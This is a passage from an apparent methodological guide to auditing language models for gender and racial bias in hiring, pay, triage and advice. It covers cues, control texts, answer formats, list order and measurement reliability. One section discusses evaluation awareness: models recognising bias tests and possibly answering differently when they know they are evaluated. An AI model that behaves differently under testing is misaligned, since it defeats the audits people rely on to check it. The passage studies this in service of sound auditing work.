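| Man, girlfriend | 85% | 85% |
| Woman, boyfriend | 62% | 62% |
| Man, boyfriend | 85% | 62% |
| Woman, girlfriend | 62% | 85% |

For couples, GAMA-Bench includes only the first two rows, where the explanations predict the same result. The other rows introduce sexual orientation, which may have its own effect. An auditor can avoid that effect by writing about siblings or flatmates.

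The benchmark's other half covers public disputes, such as stealing credit at work, and changes only the user's gender, leaving the other person's unstated. The gap in full blame shrinks to about 6 points on average, and for GPT-5.4 from 22.3 points to 2.6. The smaller gap is better evidence of harshness towards men, though only in public disputes. It does not prove that protectiveness explains the remaining 17 points, because the subject matter also changed.

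A neutral version also helps show whether models favour one group or penalise the other. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) added people with gender-neutral names to relationship conflicts. The models of the time favoured women most, then people with neutral names, then men. Comparing only women and men would not have shown where people with neutral names ranked.

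### Control texts

Almost any edit can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded a sentence instead of changing the gender, it changed its answer to 14.1%. An auditor therefore needs control texts, which are versions of the request with edits that should not affect the advice.

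The simplest control is to send the model exactly the same text again, called an identical re-render. This measures how much the answers vary without any edit (the instability floor), but not the effect of editing itself. In a test on 100 patient cases, Yang and colleagues found that edits to gender or writing style changed the answers more than repetition did in 14 of 24 comparisons. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than that of a harmless rewording.

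A sham attribute replaces the group label with an irrelevant detail in the same place. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used the word "standing" where other versions had "White" or "Black". On one task, "White" raised the average accuracy score of five models by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Adding a word therefore doesn't by itself explain the rise. In hiring, the sham can be a hobby, as in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). Bellibatlu and colleagues also include a version with a rare word, which is a useful check when some names are unusual.

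The control should change about as much text as the cue does. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the text, and 14% when they reworded 60%. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep the length constant by giving every version the same fields, each with the same number of words. When the cue is an earlier conversation, the natural control is another conversation of similar length on the same topic. One of the two collections that Tonneau and colleagues used comes close, because it matches conversations that open with the same question.

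A control can overturn a finding of bias. Yang and colleagues ran Tamkin and colleagues' 70 scenarios on two Llama models and found large raw gaps between groups, but none of the 14 comparisons showed a gap significantly larger than the effect of rewording. A model can still be biased, however, if its answers change as often after a gender swap as after a rewording. The changes after the swap could all hurt women, while those after the rewording go both ways.

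### A phrase added to one version only

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) had ten open models rate how urgently 352 children arriving at an emergency department needed care, based on their records. The baseline version contained only the clinical record. Every other version added one phrase, such as the child's race, under the heading "Additional Patient Context". The models were instructed to ignore race, language and similar details.

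Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating for 19.0% of children when a block of text added to the prompt described them as non-Hispanic Black. Describing the children as white changed 15.9% of ratings, and stating that they spoke English changed 19.0%. Random variation cannot explain these changes, because the model gave identical answers in five repeat runs. The baseline prompt had no block, so the 19.0% for children described as Black combines the effect of race with the effect of adding a block, and does not by itself show racial bias.

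It is better to compare the version with the Black label to the version with the white label. By the audit's percentages, adding the Black label led the model to rate 37 children as less urgent and 30 as more urgent, a net of seven rated less urgent. Adding the white label led it to rate 31 as less urgent and 25 as more urgent, a net of six. The difference is one child in 352, which is almost no sign that the model systematically gives Black children lower priority.

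We still cannot tell from these totals how often a child's rating depended on the label. The two labels could have produced different ratings for as few as 11 children or as many as 123, depending on how much the two sets of changed ratings overlap. Aljohani and colleagues have both ratings for every child, so they could count the children whose ratings differ.

The design is more informative about language. Stating that the child spoke English made 14% of ratings less urgent and 5% more urgent. Stating that an interpreter was needed made 9% of ratings less urgent and 17% more urgent. Both versions contain the block, so it cannot explain the difference. But the interpreter phrase is longer, and a nurse might defend extra caution for a child whose family struggles to describe the symptoms.

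### A procedure for choosing cues

1. Use several names per group. With only one, a quirk of that name looks like a group effect. Weeber and colleagues took names from North Carolina voter records and kept those for which at least 90% of bearers belonged to the group. The groups' names should also be similar in age and popularity. If the average salary recommendation varies by $2,000 from name to name, the standard error of the gap is $2,000 × √(2/*N*) for *N* names per group. That is about $2,800 with one name, $1,260 with five and $400 with 50. Repeating the analysis without each name in turn shows whether one of them is responsible for the result.
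2. Use at least two types of cue, including one that real users give. Names and earlier conversations make a good pair, because a short name leaves the rest of the request alone and a conversation is more realistic.
3. Decide whose identity changes, and change one person at a time. A swap should also not combine two cues unless the auditor tests them separately. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency care, changed the patient's stated gender and first name together, so that comparison cannot show which of them mattered.
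4. Put a control text in the same place as each cue, and send some requests twice without any change.
5. Check what the model infers. Ask it in a separate conversation to guess the user's group, with "unknown" as an option, so that the question cannot influence the advice. If it identifies 5% of the Black users, a finding of no gap says little about how it treats people it knows to be Black.
6. Report each cue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. Suppose men's recommended salaries exceed women's by $3,000 with labels and by $400 with names, but fall $600 short after earlier conversations. The average gap of $933 would hide both the large result and the reversal.

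## Choosing the form of the answer

Suppose Emily and Greg apply for the same job with the same résumé. An auditor can ask a model what to pay each, whether to interview each, how to rate each from 1 to 5, or how to rank the two. Each format can reveal a bias that another misses, but it can also produce differences unrelated to the candidates.

| Answer format | Reveals | Hides | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
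| Dollar figure | small gaps, in a unit with a plain meaning | whether the model would hire the person at all | extra weight for well-paid jobs |
| Yes or no | a decision with direct consequences | any gap that does not cross the model's threshold | dependence on how borderline the case is |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | how favourable a judgement is | opposite extremes that cancel in the average | effects of the scale's direction |
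| Ranking | preferences between similar candidates | how far apart the candidates are | effects of list order and of the other candidates |

Yes-or-no answers are the least sensitive to differences between candidates. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) prepared a résumé for each of 14 jobs, then made versions that lacked up to three required qualifications or had up to three extra ones. Four open-weight models judged them in six formats. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. When it had to answer yes or no, the model shortlisted all three versions every time. A name that lowered a candidate's score by four points would not have changed the yes-or-no answers either.

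A yes-or-no answer changes only when a candidate crosses the model's threshold, and thresholds differ between models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated acceptances from rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If both models scored Greg at 75 and Emily at 71, MiniMax-M3 would probably accept both and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only Greg. A yes-or-no audit would then find no gap in MiniMax-M3 and the largest possible gap in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though the two models gave identical scores.

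Ratings capture finer differences, but they also depend on how the scale is presented. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order of the options in survey questions, the models' average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Agree-or-disagree statements have a similar problem. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models often rejected one position on a workplace topic more strongly than they endorsed its opposite, so an auditor who uses such statements should include both sides.

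Average ratings can also hide disagreement between runs. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compares three small models' answers to the same questions about gender, posed as multiple choice, as ratings and as open questions. Where the text gave no basis for an answer, the average ratings showed almost no bias, but many individual ratings were extreme, some in line with a stereotype and some against it. (Five ratings of 1 and five of 5 average 3, as do ten ratings of 3.) The models' ranking also changed with the format. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers, where all three declined to choose more often.

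Dollar figures are easier to interpret, and an auditor can record more than one of them. Born and colleagues also compared the salary ranges that their four models suggested, which were $2,961 wider for men on average. The main difficulty is averaging across jobs. A 2% gap is $6,000 for an executive on $300,000 but $800 for a clerk on $40,000, so a plain average mostly reflects the executives. One remedy is to measure each figure against the average for the same résumé, as Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) did in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*.

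### More hireable but paid less

Gerszberg and colleagues asked models three questions about 120 real résumés: how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer. They varied the candidate's name or pronouns. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to be hired, and they were rated more qualified in nearly all the tests. Yet most of the models offered women less pay. The models answered each question separately, so an earlier decision to hire cannot have influenced the lower offers.

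The study tested old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.0), and GPT-4 and Gemini did not follow the pattern on pay. With male and female names and the plainest prompt, the hiring difference was statistically significant in only two of six models. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The study shows that bias can differ in direction between two outcomes, but it provides little evidence of how today's models treat women.

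Newer models show a similar split, but only across separate studies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used a Japanese setting and found that five models scored women 0.162 points higher on average than men with identical qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-strongest preference for women, but in Born and colleagues' salary test it had the largest gap in favour of men. The two studies differ in country, cases and task, so the answer format may not be the cause of the split.

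Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when a question could elicit a biased answer. If so, a question about hiring may trigger this more readily than a question about pay. An auditor who asked only the hiring question would conclude that the model favours women and miss the lower pay it offers them.

### Rating people singly or ranking them side by side

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar contradiction. In that study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B chose one candidate from a list of equally qualified people and, in a separate task, set a salary for one candidate at a time. The models tended to choose women but gave them lower salaries. The tasks differed both in what the models decided and in how many candidates they saw, so either difference could have caused the contradiction.

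*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied the form of the answer within one audit. Its 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education are modelled on appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe and use names that signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of requests, and divided $10,000 among the people in a set.

In the single ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, the direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 positions below white claimants. This is a small effect, equal to losing one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions below white claimants, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and Black claimants did no worse than white claimants. The cause of the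 hardship mattered much more. Claimants with an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those whose own choices were to blame.

Two months later, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 fictional profiles for each field from Morla and colleagues' benchmark and paired each profile with the 40 names Lukk had used, five for each combination of race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. The audit took 40,726 requests. Before collecting any answers, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their main test whether the gap between Black and white job candidates reverses between rating and ranking. They also planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of field, format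 and group (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female).

None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance. The main test found no reversal either, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported.

The null result is firmest for Black and white candidates in hiring rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of candidates for this comparison and used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The test ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions, but the clear penalty in FairFund-Bench was against Asian claimants, whom this test did not compare. In lending and triage rankings, the audit could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions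 respectively, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067. In ratings, Black job candidates scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half of Lukk's figure, and Black loan applicants scored 0.045 points higher. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction, so a small advantage in ratings remains plausible.

The two audits also treated ties differently. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed equal ranks, while Lukk counted them as invalid answers. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that part of the reversal may come from forcing a model to order people it would otherwise rank equally. When Lukk included the tied answers, the Asian penalty fell only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. This is some evidence against the suggestion, though models might tie more often if the instructions said they could.

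To test whether the newer models explained the difference, Vohra and Ravikiran gave them Lukk's original aid requests. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions below white ones, close to Lukk's 0.067, and Black claimants were rated 0.193 points higher, against Lukk's 0.09. Both differences run in the same direction as Lukk's, which suggests that something in the aid requests produces the reversal. But both intervals include zero (−0.173 to 0.044 for the ranking and −0.133 to 0.544 for the rating), so the rerun does not confirm Lukk's result.

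### The order of the list

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, candidates gained 0.11 positions from being listed first. This is 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect estimated for the same outcome (0.049), but the data are not sufficient to establish that the position effect is larger.

Other models favour later candidates. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. But models can favour early items when the list is long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models' choices from 160 items were concentrated near the front. An auditor therefore cannot correct for position by assuming that first place always helps.

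When a question has a right answer, the position of the options affects large models less than small ones. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option among four places. The accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B varied by as much as 56.9 percentage points in English, while GPT-5.2's varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the prompt. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. Position may matter more in a choice between two equally qualified candidates, which has no right answer. It can also interact with gender. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the judgements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o depended on whether the man or the woman came first, while people's judgements did not.

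The usual remedy is to rotate the list so that each name appears equally often in each position. This prevents position from favouring one group, but it can make a model look more neutral than it is. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options, labelled A and B, and swapped the labels in half the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with one labelling and in all 20 with the other. The model therefore chose each option half the time, as it would if it had judged them equally good.

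The same thing can happen with Emily and Greg. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of applications, a model picks whoever comes first in 60, picks Greg in both orders in 30 and picks Emily in both orders in 10. After rotation, Greg wins 60% of the time. Among the 40 pairs where the name decided the choice, he wins 75%. An auditor should report both figures, along with the share of pairs decided by position. Some of that share will be due to chance. Won and colleagues calculate that, in their set-up, a model with no preference would appear to stick to one letter on about 34% of dilemmas. Allowing the model to reason lowers the share, which for Opus fell from 61% in a command-line tool without reasoning to 22% with reasoning switched on.

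### When the model recognises a test

The simplest way to audit a ranking is to show the model one résumé under four names, one for each racial group. Models can easily recognise such a "transparent" set as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new conversation and asked what the request was for. In free answers, the models called 89% of the transparent sets tests of fairness or bias. When they chose from a list of purposes that included a fairness test, they identified 100% of the sets. The models also gave all four candidates the same rank in every transparent set.

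The models may have tied the candidates simply because their qualifications were identical, since the instructions allowed equal ranks for equal priority. Vohra and Ravikiran also used sets in which all four names came from one group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied every one of those sets too, and labelled them fairness tests just as often, so the ties are not good evidence that the models recognised the test and hid their preferences. An auditor cannot tell from these ties whether a model is unbiased or would slightly favour white names in ordinary use, because an unbiased model should tie equally qualified candidates and a slightly biased one could too.

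Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided money. When the requests were identical except for the names, the typical model divided the $10,000 equally in every set. When the requests also differed in content, equal splits fell to 2% of the sets that varied race, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be chance, because unequal payments leave more room for random gaps, and these can't cancel out in an average that ignores the direction of each model's gap.

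Lukk argues that models reserve equal splitting for race and gender, on the evidence that they almost never split the money equally between people who differed only in the cause of their hardship. But the cause of a hardship can be a reason to give someone more. Vohra and Ravikiran's comparison with hobbies is the better test because a hobby gives no such reason, and their results show no sign that models treat race specially.

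The multiple-choice question about purpose is also misleading, because its list of options evidently suggests the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran included placebo sets, in which the four profiles differed in quality but all the names came from the same group. The models chose "fairness test" for 74% of these sets, although there was no racial comparison to detect, and for 70% of the similar sets that did contain one. In free answers the figures were 5% and 2%, so the models rarely identified a racial comparison among varied profiles without the list.

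However, a model may detect a test without mentioning it in a free-form answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test requests and ordinary ones.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each request saying that it was part of an evaluation, and measured bias fell sharply in almost all the models. This suggests that the models had not already been treating the plain requests as tests, because if they had, the note would have made little difference. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models sometimes said that they were being tested, with little effect on what they did.

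### Hiding the comparison among varied profiles

An auditor can make a ranking test less obvious by giving the candidates different résumés and rotating the names among them. FairFund-Bench uses the following pattern for race, with aid requests in place of résumés:

| Set | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White name, résumé 1 | Black name, résumé 2 | Hispanic name, résumé 3 | Asian name, résumé 4 |
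| 2 | Black name, résumé 3 | White name, résumé 4 | Asian name, résumé 1 | Hispanic name, résumé 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic name, résumé 4 | Asian name, résumé 3 | White name, résumé 2 | Black name, résumé 1 |
| 4 | Asian name, résumé 2 | Hispanic name, résumé 1 | Black name, résumé 4 | White name, résumé 3 |

Each set shows four different résumés, and over the four sets each group is given every résumé once and every position in the list once. If the model ranks on quality alone, each group's average rank is 2.5. A group that averages 2.6 is ranked a tenth of a place lower, and neither its résumés nor its positions in the list can explain the difference.

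This design needs many sets, because the differences in quality are far larger than any likely effect of a name. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error fell from about ±0.11 positions with 150 sets to about ±0.05 with 750. The rotation must also be exact. In a side test of reworded instructions, their schedule accidentally gave Black names weaker applications, which produced a false gap of 0.32 rating points. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

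### Which formats to use

The first answer format an audit uses should match the model's intended use. If people will ask a chatbot what salary to request, the audit should collect dollar figures. If an employer will use the model to rank applicants, the audit should collect rankings of about as many applicants as the employer will submit. The software interface may matter less. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models return their decisions through a function call, the way one program passes a result to another, the gaps between groups did not detectably change.

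The auditor should use at least one more format to catch differences that the first one misses. A score from 0 to 100 complements a yes-or-no decision because it shows whether the model rated candidates differently even when it gave them the same decision. If Greg averages four points more than Emily but the model interviews both, the auditor should add borderline résumés to see whether the gap ever keeps her from getting an interview. When two formats give different results, as hiring and pay did, the auditor should report both.

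For rankings, the instructions should allow ties, and the report should say how often they occurred. Otherwise a model that rates two people equally must still put one first, and may do so by their place in the list. Two candidates have two possible orders, so the auditor can run both. Four candidates have 24, but a rotation like the one above balances the positions with four sets. Sets of identical applications can still reveal a model that openly favours one group, but estimates of subtler bias should come from the varied sets.

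## Why a single question is an unreliable measure

After choosing an answer format, an auditor has to decide how many questions to ask. Suppose an audit tests whether a model gives women more cautious career advice than men by asking it a single question for both Emily and Greg: "Should I ask for a raise this month?" The answers depend partly on how cautious the model's career advice is in general, but also on features of the question, such as the word "month", and on the random draw of tokens. Researchers call a measure based on one question a single-item measure.

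Classical test theory, psychology's standard account of measurement error, treats every observed score as a true score plus an error:

*X* = *T* + *E*.

The true score is the average that the same person or model would get over endless comparable measurements. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances (squared standard deviations) of the two parts add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true differences:

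reliability = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*)).

If several models' true scores for caution have a variance of 4 and the measurement errors have a variance of 6, reliability is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40, so 60% of the variation in the observed scores is noise.

### What one question leaves out

*Guidelines for choosing between multi-item and single-item scales for construct measurement* (Diamantopoulos, Sarstedt and colleagues, 2012) models the answer to a single question as *x* = *λη* + *ε*, where *x* is the answer, *η* is the trait, *λ* is how strongly the question reflects the trait, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. The auditor sees only *x*. If the language model tells Emily to wait, the auditor can't tell from this answer alone whether its advice is cautious in general or whether something about this question produced a cautious answer.

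*Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* lists three classic ways to estimate reliability. Researchers can repeat the measure later (test-retest), give a second equivalent version (parallel forms), or check how closely answers to the questions within a measure agree (internal consistency). Internal consistency is the most common in practice, but it can't be calculated for a single question.

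One question also covers only part of a broad concept. A model's caution in career advice could show up in answers about changing jobs, negotiating or reporting a manager. The model might encourage both Emily and Greg to ask for a raise but advise only Emily to stay in a safe job. Psychologists' scales for sexism and racism contain many statements for the same reason.

Finally, the answer to a single question depends on both the trait being measured and the question's wording. "Would it be risky to ask for a raise?" invites more caution than "Should I ask for a raise?", and an auditor who uses only one of them can't tell how much of the answer comes from the phrasing.

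### How much extra questions help

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over *K* comparable questions from the reliability *r* of one:

*r*<sub>K</sub> = *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.40, five questions give a reliability of 2.0 / 2.6, or 0.77, and ten give 4.0 / 4.6, or 0.87. The gains shrink quickly, so reaching 0.80 takes six questions but reaching 0.90 takes fourteen.

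"Comparable" means that each question reflects the trait equally well and that the questions' errors are unrelated. Five rewordings of one question don't meet this condition if they all mention the same month and the same raise, because the details of that situation can skew all five answers in the same way. Diamantopoulos and colleagues warn that researchers who pursue high reliability often end up with redundant questions, which make the measure less valid. An audit of career caution therefore needs questions about different decisions as well as different phrasings.

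### Why noise makes gaps look smaller

Random error leaves the average difference between two groups unchanged, but it spreads the individual answers more widely. Cohen's *d* divides the difference by that spread, so it shrinks, an effect called attenuation:

observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability.

At a reliability of 0.40, a true gap of 0.30 appears as about 0.19. With five comparable questions it would appear as 0.26, and with ten as 0.28. The sample size needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the observed gap, so the single question needs about 2.5 times as many answers as an error-free measure.

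A gap in dollars does not shrink in this way. If the true recommendations for men are $3,000 higher, random error makes that gap harder to detect but does not reduce it on average. This is a good reason to report the gap in dollars alongside *d*.

Standardised gaps can also look too large. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, then changed the employee's stated gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers shifted by 0.10 standard deviations when the researchers divided by the spread among real employees, but by 0.40 when they divided by the spread of the model's own shifts. The shifts were small and fairly uniform, so dividing by their spread made them look substantial.

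### Five ways to ask whether a model agrees

The same problems affect language models. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 statements expressing stereotypes. It put each statement into 401 templates and collected 641,600 responses.

In a separate test, the models answered five questions with the same meaning about each statement, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" They had to answer yes or no, at a temperature of zero. The answer changed at least once across the five questions for 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

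Some of those answers would have changed even without rewording. To isolate the effect of wording, Gan and colleagues took 320 of the pairs and compared asking in three different wordings with asking three times in the same wording. The answer changed in 10.5% of pairs with different wordings and in 6.3% with the same wording. Rewording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 7.5. That interval was calculated as if the 320 pairs were independent, but they come from only eight models. When the researchers allowed for this, the interval widened to −0.5 to 9.0, and the effect for individual models ranged from −8 to 15 points. The result is good evidence about these pairs but weaker evidence that rewording destabilises models in general.

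The overall share of stereotypes that a model endorsed also varied across the five wordings, by 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B and by 14 for Llama 3 70B. The models' ranking changed less. Four of the wordings gave almost the same order, but the fifth ("Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?") reversed the order of 14.3% of the pairs of models compared with the combined ranking.

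Gan and colleagues then tested how best to use 200 responses per model. They simulated small audits by sampling their existing data 10,000 times and compared each model's score with its average over 360 templates. Putting all 200 statements into one template gave scores that differed from that average by a mean of 10.63 percentage points. Drawing 200 random combinations of template and statement reduced the difference to 1.86 points. It also put 4.8% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 20.6% for the single template.

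Most of this improvement probably comes from changing more than the wording. The 360 templates covered 18 conditions, which varied the task, the tone, the role the model had to play and the source of the stereotype. The average error was still 6.28 points with four conditions and 3.80 with nine. The comparison shows only how well a small audit reproduces a large one built from the same templates, and the templates don't represent what users ask.

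Translating a question changes it more than rewording does. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched their questionnaires from Lithuanian to English, the models' average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points on scales of five or seven points, compared with a difference of 0.05 between two repeats in the same language.

### Dividing 20 calls between wordings and runs

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the classical model by splitting the error into its sources. Researchers estimate how much each source contributes and then calculate which design would reduce the total most. With *W* wordings and *R* runs of each, the error variance of an average answer is

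*σ*²<sub>wording</sub> / *W* + *σ*²<sub>run</sub> / (*WR*).

Suppose an auditor can make only 20 calls to a model to measure the salary it recommends, in thousands of dollars. The variance between question wordings is 1.0, and the variance between repeated runs of the same wording is 0.5.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.0 + 0.025 = 1.025 | $1,012 |
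| 5 | 4 | 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 | $474 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125 | $354 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 | $274 |

All four designs use the same number of runs, but the first has about eight times the error variance of the third. Running twenty wordings once each gives the most precise estimate, but the auditor cannot then separate wording effects from run-to-run variation. Running each wording twice lets the auditor estimate both.

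An auditor who runs one wording 20 times will also overstate the precision of the result. Because the wording never varies, the auditor can't measure its effect, and the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.5/20) thousand dollars, or $158, when the correct figure is $1,012. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem in real evaluations of safety and political ideology, where the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.

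Wording is not always the main source of error, however. Messing analysed AILuminate, a safety test in which model graders (language models that score other models' answers) judge whether responses are safe. The wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of grader accounted for 43.8%. Using three wordings and three graders cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many runs as the original design. Using five wordings, three graders and eight runs of each combination required 120 times as many and reduced the error by only another 5%.

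A small average effect of wording can hide larger effects on individual cases. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate school lessons from transcripts under several prompting strategies, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The prompting strategy alone accounted for about 2% of the variance in the error, although this estimate was very uncertain. Particular combinations of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14%. A prompt that raises the ratings of some lessons and lowers those of others has little effect on the average, but it matters to the teachers concerned.

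The variances therefore have to come from a pilot, and Messing recommends a small one that combines every factor likely to vary in use. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, uses the same theory to decide whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both.

A bias audit measures the gap between two groups, so a change in wording adds error only if it affects the groups differently. If a new wording raises the figures for both Emily and Greg by $2,000, the gap stays the same. In Gaebler and colleagues' hiring audit, rewording the instructions moved the gaps only slightly more than chance would, which suggests that this error is sometimes small. Tonneau and colleagues found that the choice of cue mattered far more than run-to-run variation with GPT-5.2. If a pilot shows a similar pattern, the auditor should use most of the calls to test different cues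 and wordings instead of repeating the same prompts.

### Why Cronbach's alpha can mislead

Researchers who ask several questions usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of questions, *K*, and the average correlation between their answers, *r̄*:

*α* = *Kr̄* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r̄*).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula with the average correlation in place of one question's reliability. Five questions with an average correlation of 0.40 have an alpha of 0.77, which is above the conventional minimum of 0.70.

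Alpha can help an auditor decide which answers to average. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), an audit with 243,000 responses, asked three questions in each of ten situations. It lowered the threshold for alpha to 0.60 because answers on a four-point scale vary little. Four situations, including attendance problems and disciplinary referrals, still fell below the threshold, so the audit did not average their answers. That was sensible, since questions whose answers don't vary together may be measuring different things.

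A high alpha does not show what the questions measure. If some models tend to agree with any statement, answers to five unrelated statements will correlate across models. Yet *MindShift* (2025) counts alphas of around 0.8 among its evidence that a personality test designed for people is valid for language models.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit shows how far the two can diverge. They started with 263 employees' answers to 68 questions on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They then gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and role, and had it answer as each of them. They calculated alpha for every model on every group of related questions, and it was higher than the human value in 79% of cases, by a median of 0.05. Repeated runs also agreed well, and for most of the models tested, test-retest reliability was higher than the published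 figure for people.

By these measures the simulated employees were at least as reliable as real ones, but they failed several tests of validity. A simple classifier could tell every model's answers from the employees' almost perfectly. The models also often failed to separate ideas that people distinguish. In their answers, 67% of pairs of related subscales overlapped too much, compared with 33% in the human data. A formula built from the simulated answers predicted real employees' performance worse, on average, than guessing the mean for everyone.

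The likely reason is that the models' answers were too consistent. Real people contradict themselves. For example, someone can be absorbed in their work but doubtful about a reorganisation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a profile to a single impression, such as "hardworking", and answer every question to fit it. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes the same pattern in simulated survey answers, which rise and fall together. This raises alpha but loses the variety found among people.

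The models also answered all 68 questions in one conversation, so an early answer could influence later ones. When the researchers gave five models the questionnaires in separate conversations, the scores shifted by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. They did not test whether separating the questionnaires reduced the excess consistency. It is safer for auditors to ask each question in a new conversation, unless the audit is about long conversations.

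Alpha also depends on the test material. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. The version of alpha for yes-or-no items was 0.5223 for the model's marks, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for a fully correct set of marks. In simulations with the same error rate, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the science answers varied in quality. Alpha is therefore a poor measure of how well the model marked.

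### When one question is enough

Some researchers defend single questions for measuring concrete ideas. Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007), in *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs*, tested four print advertisements and found that one question about people's attitude to an advertisement predicted their attitude to the brand as well as several questions did. They recommend single questions when both the object and the attribute are concrete, as in how much someone likes a particular advertisement. According to ARF, an advertising research organisation, a review of 189 studies found the same effect sizes with single and multiple questions for such concrete ideas.

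Diamantopoulos and colleagues repeated the advertising test with 520 students and got a different result. For three of the four products, each question about the advertisement, used alone, predicted attitude to the brand significantly less well than the full set of questions did. In the insurance test, the full set correlated at 0.82 with attitude to the brand, while single questions ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Some questions did well for one product and badly for another, so a researcher could not have picked a good one in advance.

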